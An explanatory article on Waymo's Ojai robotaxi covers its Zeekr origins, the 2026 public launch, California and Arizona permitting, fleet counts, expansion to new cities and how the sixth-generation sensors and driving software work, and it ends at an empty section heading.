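# Waymo's Ojai robotaxi: the first public rides of May 2026 and what followed

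## What is the Ojai, and where did it come from?

On May 28, 2026, Waymo announced in *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) that it would give selected members of the public free rides in the Ojai, a new driverless minivan, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. By late August, any paying customer in those cities could be matched with one, as Newmobility.news reported in *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026).

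The Ojai is a robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Customers order one through a phone app. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, began in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project. It reported more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week across California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a January filing to California's regulators. By May its total had passed 20 million trips.

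Waymo buys its cars from automakers and fits them with the Waymo Driver, its name for the sensors, computers and software that do the driving. For years the cars were ordinary consumer models, first the Chrysler Pacifica minivan and then the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric crossover that is still in the fleet. The I-Pace uses the fifth-generation Waymo Driver, and the Ojai is the first vehicle to use the sixth.

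### What "fully autonomous" means

A fully autonomous ride has no human driver or safety monitor in the car. The Waymo Driver steers, brakes and accelerates for the whole trip. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how people assist remotely on some trips. When the software needs more information about a scene, it sends a request to a Remote Assistance agent. The agent can look through the car's cameras and suggest a route around an obstruction or a multi-point turn, for example, which the software then uses or discards. Agents do not watch the cars continuously. The median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad.

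Waymo has a US-based Event Response Team for crashes and safety incidents, and only its members could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Other staff talk to riders through the car's speakers, and roadside crews fetch vehicles that cannot continue.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 cars. Even allowing for cars that are off the road, that is too few agents to be driving the fleet remotely. The ratio does not show how often the cars need help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven self-driving vehicle companies, including Waymo, for that information, and all seven refused to provide it, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Markey's staff also cited a federal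 crash-safety agency's investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after acting on incorrect information from a remote agent. The software is designed to be able to reject bad advice, but it does not catch every mistake.

A driverless car may also drive itself only within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds and weather for which its maker designed the system and, in California, for which the state has approved it. The domain that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved for Waymo in November 2025 covers every type of road from freeways to driveways, all speed limits, all hours, and rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has accumulated widely on the roadway. The same terms apply to the I-Pace and the Ojai, even though Waymo says the Ojai's hardware will allow it to enter snowier cities.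 Waymo can also narrow the limits by place, hour or weather. If a car meets conditions outside those limits, its software should bring it to what regulators call a minimal risk condition, which usually means pulling over somewhere safe.

### Sweden, China and Arizona

Waymo's partner on the Ojai is Zeekr, a premium electric-car brand that the Chinese group Geely founded in early 2021. Geely also owns Volvo, Lotus and Polestar. When it announced the partnership, Zeekr (2021) gave the design and development work to CEVT, an engineering centre in Gothenburg, Sweden, that Geely set up in 2013. Waymo's designers worked with Geely's studio in the same city.

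Zeekr builds the base van in the Chinese port city of Ningbo, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026). The vans cross the Pacific without self-driving sensors or computers, and Waymo installs its driving system, the Waymo Driver, at a factory in Mesa, Arizona. The companies planned this split from the beginning. Zeekr announced in 2021 that Waymo would take delivery of the vehicles in the United States and add the Waymo Driver there. The split has since become legally important because US rules now restrict Chinese technology in connected cars.

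The label "Chinese robotaxi" is therefore misleading about the driving system, although the car is built in China and a Chinese company owns the brand. Newmobility.news called the car "Swedish-developed, Chinese-built, and Americanized by Waymo", which is roughly accurate.

### From partnership to Ojai

Waymo and Zeekr announced their project on December 28, 2021. Waymo (2021) promised a flat floor, a low step, generous legroom and a body with no B-pillar, the post between a car's front and rear doors. It also said riders would "one day" sit in a cabin without a steering wheel or pedals. Zeekr's announcement, however, described a cabin that could come with or without driver controls.

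In November 2022, Waymo showed a prototype at an event in downtown Los Angeles. It had no steering wheel or mirrors, and a large tablet sat in the middle of the dashboard. The Verge noted in *Waymo's new robotaxi is an all-electric people mover with no steering wheel* (2022) that Waymo would need an exemption from federal safety standards to put it on the road in that form. But the van could also be fitted with a steering wheel. Photographers had spotted a test vehicle with one in Sweden that March, and the Petersen Automotive Museum in Los Angeles, which has exhibited a prototype from 2022, describes the wheel and side mirrors as removable in *2022 Zeekr CM1e Prototype*. CM1e is Zeekr's internal code for the van.

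The first few test vehicles reached the United States in the first half of 2024. That August, Waymo presented the van as the vehicle for its sixth-generation system, and in December Zeekr began producing the base vehicle. The van appeared as the Zeekr RT at the CES technology show in Las Vegas in January 2025.

Waymo kept that name for a year. At the next CES, in January 2026, it renamed the vehicle the Ojai (pronounced "oh-hi"), after a small California town in the mountains above Los Angeles. Waymo's spokesman Chris Bonelli told George (2026), in *Waymo's New Zeekr Cab Has A Real Name*, that American consumers are not especially familiar with the Zeekr brand. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Zeekr A No-Go, Waymo Ojai A Go* (2026) suggested another motive, that Waymo would rather not advertise a Chinese supplier. That is plausible given the politics of Chinese cars in America, but CleanTechnica offered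 no evidence, and the company's only explanation on record is Bonelli's. The van shown at CES had a steering wheel.

The old name still appears in official paperwork. In its California report on a January 25 crash, less than three weeks after the renaming, Waymo (2026) listed the vehicle as a 2025 Zeekr CM1e. A search for "Ojai" in crash or customs records will miss vehicles listed only under Zeekr's name.

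### The basic specification

Some of the published figures describe the 2022 prototype and some the van now in service, and the two differ in places.

| Feature | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Riders | Up to four; the driver's seat is off-limits | Waymo's rules for riders |
| Length | 15.4 ft (4.7 m) | 2022 prototype, The Verge |
| Wheelbase | 9.8 ft (3.0 m) | 2022 prototype, The Verge |
| Turning circle | Under 32 ft (10 m) | 2022 prototype, The Verge |
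| Battery | 93 kWh | Current van, CleanTechnica |
| Electrical system | 800 volts | Current van, CleanTechnica |
| Motor | One, driving the rear wheels, 200 kW (268 hp) | Current van, US certification documents |

The number of seats often causes confusion. The prototype had five forward-facing seats, two in front and three behind, and no steering wheel, so passengers could in principle have used them all. The production van keeps this layout but has a steering wheel at the front left seat, where riders may not sit. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) therefore calls it a "four-seat minivan".

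The certification documents on file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, list a 93 kWh battery. George wrote in January 2026 that the van "is believed to have" a 76 kWh pack, but attributed that figure to unnamed reports, so the certification documents are more trustworthy. George and CleanTechnica agree that the battery runs at 800 volts, which allows faster charging, though earlier vans seem to have had a 400-volt battery. The motor, or at least its rating, has also changed. The Petersen Automotive Museum lists 310 kW for its prototype, while the certification documents list 200 kW. Waymo has published no official range.

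The Ojai is built on a platform that Zeekr calls SEA-M. A platform is the set of structural and electrical parts that a manufacturer shares across several models. SEA-M is a version of Geely's general electric-car platform, which Zeekr also used for its first car, the 001. Jost, in *Waymo transportation-as-a-service vehicle underpinned by Zeekr SEA-M platform*, explained that Zeekr meant SEA-M for robotaxis, multi-purpose vehicles and delivery vans. The flat floor and wheels near the corners make room for a large cabin in a vehicle of fairly modest length. On the prototype, the wheelbase is nearly 64 percent of the van's length. Two door panels on each side slide apart, leaving one wide opening because there is no B-pillar between them.

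Zeekr also sells a consumer minivan in China, the Mix, which is closely related to the Ojai and has the same pillarless sides.

### Is it the first purpose-built robotaxi?

A purpose-built robotaxi is designed for driverless ride-hailing, unlike a consumer car fitted with a driving system later. Quartz (2026) called the Ojai Waymo's first vehicle designed from the ground up as a robotaxi, and much of the coverage has used similar wording.

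Waymo had already designed one car from the ground up, though: the Firefly, a small prototype from the Google years that it retired in 2017. The Verge therefore counted the Zeekr van as Waymo's second ground-up design. Unlike the Ojai, the Firefly had no steering wheel. But it was a test vehicle, as Newsio noted in *A quick look at Waymo's custom, steering wheel-less robotaxi* (2022), and Waymo built its commercial service on the Pacifica and the I-Pace. The Ojai is the first vehicle that Waymo has had designed for ride-hailing and then used to carry paying customers. In that sense the phrase is accurate, but only for Waymo, since Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, unveiled its own purpose-built vehicle in 2020.

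The evidence best fits George's account that the Ojai shares a good deal of hardware with other Zeekrs but is made only for Waymo. Building a dedicated body on a shared platform is normal practice in the car industry, and it differs greatly from adding sensors to a finished Jaguar. The InsideEVs article *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time* described the van as a heavily modified version of an existing Zeekr electric vehicle, which would make it more like the I-Pace. The order of events suggests otherwise, since Zeekr and Waymo announced a ride-hailing vehicle in 2021 and showed it in 2022, while Zeekr did not show the Mix until the Beijing motor show of April 2024. Nobody outside the companies knows which design the engineers drew first, and the two may well have been developed together.

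The steering wheel is harder to reconcile with the label. Every Ojai in service has driving controls that riders may not touch, leaving four of its five seats for riders, although Newmobility.news wrote that the Ojai, unlike the I-Pace, does not need a cabin designed around a conventional driver.

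## What began on May 28, 2026, and how did the service open up?

The Ojai's first passengers were Waymo employees, who began taking driverless trips in February 2026. By early May, Waymo was also running Ojais in Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel. On May 28, Waymo announced rides for a small part of the public, without giving a firm starting date.

### The announcement

In its post that day, Waymo said the free public rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix would begin "in the coming weeks". It planned to admit more riders over the following months, add new cities including Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego, and open the service more widely later in the year. The company also promised rides "soon" in a post on X that day, which TTNews (2026) reproduced.

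The first public trips probably came days or weeks after May 28, on a date Waymo's post does not give, although some news reports treat May 28 as the first day of service. Electrek's *Waymo starts offering rides in new Ojai robotaxi with 6th-gen Driver* said Waymo was "beginning to offer" trips, and Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo's new Zeekr-made Ojai robotaxi starts public rides in CA and AZ*, wrote that the company had "started opening public rides". But Alvarez also wrote that people could sign up for the rides over the coming weeks, which fits Waymo's own timetable. The trips can't have started much later than June, because on August 19 a Waymo spokesperson told the Phoenix television station ABC15 that early riders there had been taking free trips "for months".

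Sources differ by a day on the date of the announcement. *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026) puts it on Wednesday, May 27, when photographers were already taking pictures of Ojais in Venice Beach and San Francisco. Bloomberg and Waymo's post on X date it to Thursday, May 28.

### The Trusted Testers

Anyone who wanted an early ride had to download the Waymo app and sign up as a "Trusted Tester". Waymo then invited people from that group, but did not say in its post how it would choose them. The testers had volunteered to try a new vehicle and paid nothing for it, so their opinions were probably kinder than ordinary customers' would have been.

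Waymo wanted feedback on "this novel experience", meaning the experience of riding in the van, which has sliding doors, a flat floor and three screens. It reviews driving safety separately, before deploying a system on public roads. In August the spokesperson told ABC15 that Waymo had used the testers' input to "refine the Ojai experience", but ABC15 did not report any specific examples.

The trial conditions were fairly easy. TTNews reported that Waymo was introducing the van in places it had already tested well, with favourable weather and traffic. Waymo had also taken all its cars off freeways that May. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, dated their return to the end of July, more than two months later, and freeway access came back gradually. Most of the testers' trips must therefore have been on ordinary streets.

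### Permits and fares

The only reason Waymo gave for offering free rides was feedback, but in California it also had no permission to charge. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the operator may collect fares. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), the letter that eventually approved fares in the Ojai, explains how the process works.

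A manufacturer must first apply to the DMV for a deployment permit and define the operating domain. The DMV grants the permit if the application is complete and it judges that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk of death or injury. A company with a permit needs the DMV's approval before making certain changes, such as driving in new areas. The DMV approved the Ojai on November 21, 2025, together with large new areas of Northern and Southern California. Waymo's employees started riding about three months later.

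The CPUC deals with the passenger's side of the service. A company must give it a Passenger Safety Plan that explains, among other things, how riders will find the right car, get in and out safely and reach a person for help, and how the company will respond to hostile people inside or outside the vehicle. These measures must also work for riders with disabilities. If a change to the service materially affects the plan, the company must file a new version.

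Waymo filed its new version, covering both the Ojai and the new areas, on January 28, 2026. The additions included a way for riders to sound the horn to find their car, a prompt on the cabin screen for urgent help, and a tool that lets support staff arrange a replacement ride when a trip is cut short.

CPUC staff took six and a half months to approve the plan. They had approved Waymo's two previous revisions in about six weeks in 2024 and about eight weeks in 2025. This time, on May 1, they asked how Waymo keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars and how it protects riders when something disrupts the whole service. Waymo answered on May 15. The deadline for objections to its answer was May 28, the day of the Ojai announcement, and staff approved the plan on August 14. Huneycutt gave no reason for the eleven weeks between the deadline and the approval.

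Waymo could therefore carry the public in Ojais in California that summer only if the rides were free. The CPUC has had separate rules since 2018 for pilot services that charge no fares, and the Trusted Tester rides presumably ran under those. Waymo did not mention the pending application in its May post.

Arizona requires much less. Under a 2021 state law, a company may run cars without a driver once it has given the state's transportation department a plan for how police and other emergency crews should deal with the cars, and a written statement that the cars can, among other things, obey traffic laws and stop safely if the driving system fails. Arizona has no equivalent of the CPUC's review of a passenger plan for each new vehicle. Waymo already ran a paid service in Phoenix, so it could probably have charged for Ojai rides there from the start. It didn't, which suggests that it wanted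 a trial period anyway and that California's timetable was only part of the reason for the free rides.

### August 19

Five days after the California approval, Waymo opened the Ojai to all its riders in the three cities. According to Engadget's *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, this was the company's second expansion within a week, after it received permission to carry passengers in Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo told ABC15 in Phoenix that it was ready to "begin commercial operations" with the van. The free trial ended, and the Ojai became part of the regular paid service.

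Waymo's California ridership rose sharply soon afterwards. Hubbard calculated from CPUC data that the company averaged about 288,000 driverless rides a week there in July and August, and about 357,000 in September. It is unclear how much of the increase came from the Ojai, because the totals include the Jaguars and the freeways were reopening to Waymo's cars over the same weeks. The share of miles driven with no rider aboard also rose, from 41.1 percent in the second quarter to 47.9 percent in the third. Hubbard offered several possible explanations, including a fleet growing faster than demand and cars preparing for new territory, but the data don't show which is right.

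Waymo's quarterly filing to the CPUC listed 18 counties in its territory, up from five, which matches the area the commission approved in August. The public version of the filing does not show how many trips took place in each district, so Hubbard read the longer list as a statement of intent. Waymo has said it will expand into the area gradually.

### How many Ojais are in service?

Waymo was launching around 100 Ojais in May, according to *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles*. That was a small share of its US fleet of about 4,000. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) reported that the commercial fleet included about 300 Ojais by the August opening. That is an increase of roughly 17 vans a week over twelve weeks, which is slow for a company that had imported thousands of base vehicles.

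The August figure is still the latest for the whole fleet, and only local counts have appeared since. Las Vegas started in September with a few dozen vehicles, most of them Ojais. On October 7, the blogger Mario Herger filmed a Waymo depot in San Francisco and counted about 102 Ojais and 98 Jaguars. He wrote that it was the first time the Ojais had outnumbered the Jaguars (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*).

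One depot held a third as many Ojais as the entire August fleet, which suggests that the number had grown a good deal by October. But the count is weak evidence about the mix of vehicles on the streets, because Herger filmed cars that were parked in the middle of the afternoon rather than carrying passengers. Some of the vans may have been waiting to enter service.

On October 6, Waymo introduced a second version of the Ojai, a silver van with new seats, rear armrests and a wireless phone charger. Waymo was road-testing the silver vans while the Mesa factory increased production, and it planned to put them into service in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas within weeks.

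### The next cities

In May, Waymo named Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego as the next cities for the Ojai. It opened rides to the public in all three before the end of September, and also in Tampa, which was not on the May list.

| City | First public riders in the Ojai | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix | Weeks after May 28 | August 19 |
| San Diego | September 1 | October 14 |
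| Tampa | September 1 | October 14 |
| Denver | September 1 | Not by late October |
| Las Vegas | September 14 | Not by late October |

In a July 8 post, *From the road* (2026), Waymo announced that it would soon drive in all four new cities without a specialist behind the wheel, again carrying only employees at first. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* that driverless trips for Alphabet employees started in Las Vegas the same day, with the other three cities due in the following weeks.

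Waymo opened the service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on September 1. Tens of thousands of people in each city had already signed up, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), and the company let them in gradually. Unlike in May, it did not offer free trips. Waymo's marketing chief, Suzanne Philion, said the launches brought the "newest vehicle platform" to more riders, but did not say how many of the cars were Ojais.

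In Denver, Waymo began with selected users of its app and added others on a rolling basis (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). Paterson, a local radio reporter, had taken a ride by September 25 (Paterson, 2026, *Waymo has arrived in Denver*). Waymo's news posts from then until late October don't mention opening the service to everyone in Denver. Denver is the only one of the four new cities with properly snowy winters, and Waymo has promoted the Ojai partly for its ability to handle snow.

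The Las Vegas service opened on September 14. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, described its fleet as Waymo's first to consist mainly of Ojais. Waymo was inviting riders, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*, so Herger overstated the access by writing that the cars were available to the general public. On October 21, the company was still planning to admit more people over time "before opening to everyone". By then, riders with access could travel to and from Harry Reid International Airport. The service area was 24 square miles, including much of the Strip. Zoox, a direct competitor, had begun charging for robotaxi rides in the city in August.

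Of the three cities on the May list, San Diego was where Waymo expanded fastest. It opened the service there to anyone with the app on October 14 and extended it north to La Jolla later that month.

### Opposition in San Diego

The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the city's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis, had tried to stop the expansion, as had its Taxicab Advisory Committee. Both filed protests with the CPUC against Waymo's January application.

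The transit agency feared that stalled Waymo cars would block streets or trolley tracks, and cited San Francisco's December 2025 power outage as an example. It also argued that robotaxis would damage the taxi trade, and that cities and counties should have a say in whether the service comes to them. The taxi committee was concerned mainly with jobs and small businesses. It argued that the gap between taxis, which local regulators oversee, and Waymo, which they don't, would widen and put more drivers out of work. The committee asked the CPUC to reject the application.

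Waymo replied that the protests raised policy questions the commission had already decided, including whether cities should have a veto. CPUC staff agreed. Under the commission's rules, nobody may use a protest of this kind to object to policy when a company is following rules the commission has already set. Staff checked only whether Waymo's safety plan met the requirements. They referred local control to a separate rulemaking and questions about safe driving to the DMV.

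The protesters therefore lost without a ruling on whether they were right. Their first complaint may still have had some effect, because CPUC staff questioned Waymo on two subjects in May, and one was its handling of major disruptions. But Huneycutt did not connect those questions to the complaint, and staff may well have already had the San Francisco outage in mind.

The CPUC also received 29 favourable responses to the application in the first round, from groups including disability organisations, cycling groups, chambers of commerce and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. When it invited comments on Waymo's further answers in May, it received no protests and eight responses, all favourable. Half of the eight came from groups that had already written in.

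### Can riders choose an Ojai?

Customers apparently cannot choose to ride in an Ojai. The Trusted Testers had that option, but the August opening only made every customer in the three cities eligible for one. In Los Angeles, the vans run alongside the Jaguars (Garcia, 2026, *Waymo launches new Ojai electric vans in Los Angeles*), and a customer may get either. Waymo's news posts through late October announce no way to request a particular vehicle. The chance of getting an Ojai therefore depends on the local fleet and is probably highest in Las Vegas.

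## How does the sixth-generation driving system work?

The Ojai has newer sensors and computers than Waymo's Jaguars. Its sixth-generation Waymo Driver has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of external microphones. Throughout the trip, the software repeatedly combines their data into a model of the surroundings, predicts what other road users will do, picks a path and checks it before the van follows it.

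Most public information about the system comes from Waymo's own posts and talks, which describe the design in some detail but include few measurements. It is therefore easier to explain how the system is meant to work than how well it works.

### What each sensor measures

Cameras record colour and fine detail. They are the only sensors on the van that can distinguish a red traffic light from a green one or read the words on a sign. But they need external light, so they work poorly in the dark. Glare and dirt on the lens also degrade the image, and a single image doesn't directly measure distance.

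Lidar supplies its own light by sending out laser pulses, and it times their reflections. The distance to an object is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so a pulse that returns after one millionth of a second has hit something 150 metres away. Many such readings form a "point cloud", a three-dimensional picture made of dots that shows the size, shape and position of objects by day or night. Short-range lidars also add distances to camera images, which Waymo (2026) considers critical around pedestrians and opening car doors. Waymo described the accuracy as centimetre-scale in that February post and as "millimeter precision" in August, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), but gave no test results for either figure.

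Radar uses radio waves, which pass through rain, fog and dust much better than light does. It also measures speed directly, because a wave that bounces off an approaching object comes back at a slightly higher frequency. However, radar produces a coarser picture. Ordinary car radars track moving objects well but have more trouble with stationary ones, since a stopped car and a roadside sign both approach at the speed of the car carrying the radar. Waymo (2020) introduced a higher-resolution "imaging radar" with the fifth generation, partly to detect objects that are stopped or barely moving, and the sixth generation builds on it.

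Waymo placed the microphones around the roof dome to reduce wind noise. They pick up sirens and railway crossings, and the software can often tell which direction a siren is coming from before the emergency vehicle is in view. On an August ride in Denver, Bonelli told The Colorado Sun (2026) that the height of the dome's sensors let the system track vehicles three ahead.

### From sensor data to a path

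The software first works out exactly where the van is by matching live sensor data to a detailed map that Waymo made in advance, as Automotive Dive explained. Waymo treats the map as one more input, because roads change and a temporary stop sign won't be on it. Knowing the permanent layout leaves more computing power for whatever is new or moving.

A neural network then interprets the scene. It is a compact version of Waymo's Foundation Model, a large network that the company adapts to several tasks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the main components.

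The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. Suppose the radar detects something approaching at 15 mph, the lidar finds a tall, narrow shape in the same place, and a camera image shows a person on two wheels. The encoder should combine these readings into one cyclist with a position, direction and speed. It also produces embeddings, sets of numbers that carry details a simple label would lose. Waymo tuned the encoder for speed and accuracy, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, when "milliseconds really matter". Waymo's descriptions of the encoder don't mention the microphones, so it is unclear where sound enters the process.

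A slower component, the driving VLM (vision-language model), is a network trained on both pictures and text that works from camera images. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and refined it on driving data. It is meant for rare situations in which the physical layout of the road is a poor guide. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane past it is clear, the VLM can signal that the van should turn around or take another route. It can also help interpret a police officer's hand signals at a crash. Waymo says VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack the spatial awareness to drive on their own.

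Both components feed the World Decoder, which predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories for the van. A trajectory sets out where the van should be at each moment, so it determines speed as well as direction. A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) lists driving actions and predictions about other road users as outputs of the same decoder. Combining them makes sense because each depends on the other. For example, a driver in the next lane may slow down if the Ojai starts to merge, or may speed up to close the gap.

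Waymo's researchers have also developed a simpler design called EMMA. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes it as a Gemini-based model that takes in camera images, a command such as "turn left" and a text description of the car's recent movement, then outputs the points the car should pass through. Understanding AI noted that the system in Waymo's cars is a hybrid because it adds the fusion encoder to a model of this type.

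Before the van follows a trajectory, a separate validation layer checks it against physical limits and traffic law, and should block any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The Foundation Model makes this check easier by listing objects and road features explicitly, alongside the embeddings. Software can then calculate whether a planned path crosses a cyclist's predicted position. That would be much harder in a pure "end-to-end" system, where one network turns raw pixels into steering commands.

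Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but the World Decoder produces some of the signals the layer uses. If the sensors or the encoder miss an object, the layer could miss it too. The layer also doesn't prevent every bad decision. California temporarily barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after incidents that included three of them entering an active construction zone, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

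### How Waymo trains the software

The full-size models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses them as "teachers" and trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what they do, a technique called distillation. The student models run in the car.

Much of the training takes place in simulation. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation, in which traffic responds to the software's driving, because the traffic in a replayed recording won't react if the software brakes earlier than the real car did. The software receives rewards for good driving and penalties for bad driving, a method called reinforcement learning.

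Another model, the Critic, flags poor driving in both simulated and real trips. Waymo generates better responses to those situations, adds them to the training data and tests the revised software in simulation before releasing it. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains because Waymo builds both from the same Foundation Model, so they could share blind spots.

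In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the World Model, which generates artificial camera and lidar data for these simulations. One demonstration began with a real encounter with a wrong-way vehicle, then continued with generated images. The model lets Waymo practise events that are too rare or dangerous to stage on a road, but this is useful only if the simulation is realistic enough.

### The fifth and sixth generations compared

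| | Fifth generation (Jaguar I-Pace) | Sixth generation (Ojai) |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |
| Total, without microphones | 40 | 23 |
| Stated range | Lidar over 300 m; cameras over 500 m | Overlapping views up to 500 m |
| Camera resolution | No figure in Waymo's launch post | 17 megapixels |
| Computing | No figure in Waymo's launch post | "More" than the fifth, but no figure |

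Electrek reported that the sixth generation has 42 percent fewer sensors than the fifth, which matches the drop from 40 to 23, or 42.5 percent. EE World lists 29 cameras and six radars for the fifth generation, and Waymo's 2020 post describes one lidar on the roof and four around the sides. Sixteen of the 17 sensors Waymo removed are cameras, and the number of radars did not change.

The range figures differ less than Waymo's marketing suggests. The company said in 2020 that the fifth-generation cameras could identify pedestrians and stop signs more than 500 metres away. For the sixth generation, Waymo (2024) promised overlapping fields of view up to 500 metres in all directions. That may well be better coverage, but it isn't a longer maximum camera range. Waymo says the new lidar reaches farther than the old one but doesn't say how far.

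Waymo moved more of the processing onto chips it designed itself, which reduced the number of separate components. Its posts don't give a processing speed for either generation.

### Do fewer sensors mean less perception?

The new 17-megapixel cameras record about 17 million points in each image, roughly twice as many as an 8-megapixel camera and more than three times as many as a 5-megapixel one. Waymo says this lets it cover the area around the vehicle with fewer cameras. With sensors of the same shape, a 17-megapixel camera can cover a view about 46 percent wider and taller than an 8-megapixel camera at the same level of detail.

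Waymo also cites the new camera's dynamic range, its ability to record very bright and very dark areas in the same image. This helps when a pedestrian stands in shadow beside oncoming headlights. The company says the new cameras outperform those on the Jaguar, but it hasn't said whether all 13 have the 17-megapixel sensor.

Sensor placement also matters, because one well-placed camera can replace two that overlap heavily. Waymo (2020) described arranging the fifth-generation sensors so they did not block one another's view. For the sixth generation, Waymo worked with its manufacturing partners to prepare the base vehicles, which probably gave it more freedom in placing sensors than it had with the Jaguar.

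Waymo also argues for redundancy, meaning that one sensor can compensate when another fails. Cameras, lidar and radar all cover the full area around the van, and they tend to fail for different reasons. For example, low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar. Tesla has cut hardware much further, leaving out lidar altogether.

Some conditions, however, affect several sensors at once. In The Denver Gazette (2025), Morteza Lahijanian, an associate professor at the University of Colorado Boulder who develops algorithms for autonomy, asked how Waymo's cars would distinguish objects or read signs under snow, and how they would handle hail that could damage the roof sensors. He thought Waymo needed to do more testing.

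Lahijanian was talking about weather, but his examples also show the limits of redundant sensors. If snow covers a sign, no camera, lidar or radar can read it. The map may help if the sign is permanent, but not if a road crew put it up that morning. A hailstorm could damage several roof sensors, although Waymo said in 2024 that its fifth-generation cars already operated in hail.

With 13 cameras instead of 29, each one probably covers a larger area, so a failure would leave a bigger gap for the lidar and radar to fill. Waymo says it kept the redundancy that safety requires, but it hasn't shown how much of the camera view remains when one camera fails. Its argument for fewer sensors is plausible, but the published evidence includes no outside tests of it.

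### Keeping the sensors clear in rain, dirt and snow

The Ojai has no driver to wipe its sensors, so it cleans them itself. Bonelli told The Colorado Sun that many of the sensor housings can clean themselves and have heaters to prevent ice buildup. *Is Waymo ready for winter?* reports that Waymo has also installed tiny wipers to clear snow from the rooftop lidar, and that the sixth generation has more powerful heaters. Waymo can change the cleaning equipment to suit the climate, so an Ojai in Phoenix may differ from one in Denver.

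Rain and snow in the air can still interfere with sensors that have been cleaned. Waymo developed new radar algorithms to improve performance in both. It also changed how the lidar illuminates the scene and processes reflections, to help it work through bad weather and spray from other vehicles on freeways.

The software must also adapt its driving to road conditions. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says the system can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. When it detects poor grip, it adjusts the van's speed, acceleration and braking. Each car also shares road conditions with the rest of the local fleet, so one that finds an icy street can warn those behind it.

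Even with good sensors, the cars cannot drive on every wet road. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on November 23, 2026, because of forecast storms and exceptionally high tides. Some of its cars had stalled in heavy rain the week before, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026).

### An example: a stopped car in heavy rain at night

An example shows how the sensors complement one another. Suppose an Ojai is travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, on an unlit road in heavy rain, and a dark car with no lights has broken down in its lane 150 metres ahead.

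The radar would probably detect the car first. It measures a large object approaching at 20 metres per second, the Ojai's own speed, so the object must be stationary. A metal sign beside the road would approach at the same speed, so speed alone doesn't prove there is a car in the lane. The imaging radar's finer resolution helps establish where the object is.

Rain scatters some of the lidar's pulses and produces stray reflections. These shift between scans as the raindrops move, but reflections from the car stay in a consistent place. As the Ojai gets closer, the lidar's points outline something as wide as a car, with its base on the road.

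The cameras may record little until the headlights reach the car. They can then pick out its rear reflectors and number plate, and perhaps a person standing beside it. The microphones help only if an emergency vehicle is approaching. The map shows whether there is another lane and whether a permanent structure could explain the radar reading.

The fusion encoder should combine all this sensor data to identify a single stopped car. The World Decoder then has to estimate whether somebody might step out of the car and whether traffic in the next lane leaves room to pass. It can plan to change lanes or stop, and the validation layer checks the plan.

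Early detection gives the Ojai more room to stop. At 20 metres per second on a wet road, it needs 50 metres to brake if it can slow by 4 metres per second every second, because braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. Half a second of processing adds another 10 metres. Detecting a stationary car at 150 metres would therefore leave 90 metres to spare, while detecting it at 50 metres would be too late to stop in the lane.

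The 500-metre figure is the reach of the system's overlapping fields of view. The system may not recognise every object at that distance in a storm, and Waymo does not say in its posts how far away the system can detect a dark car in heavy rain.

### Winter testing and public rides in snow

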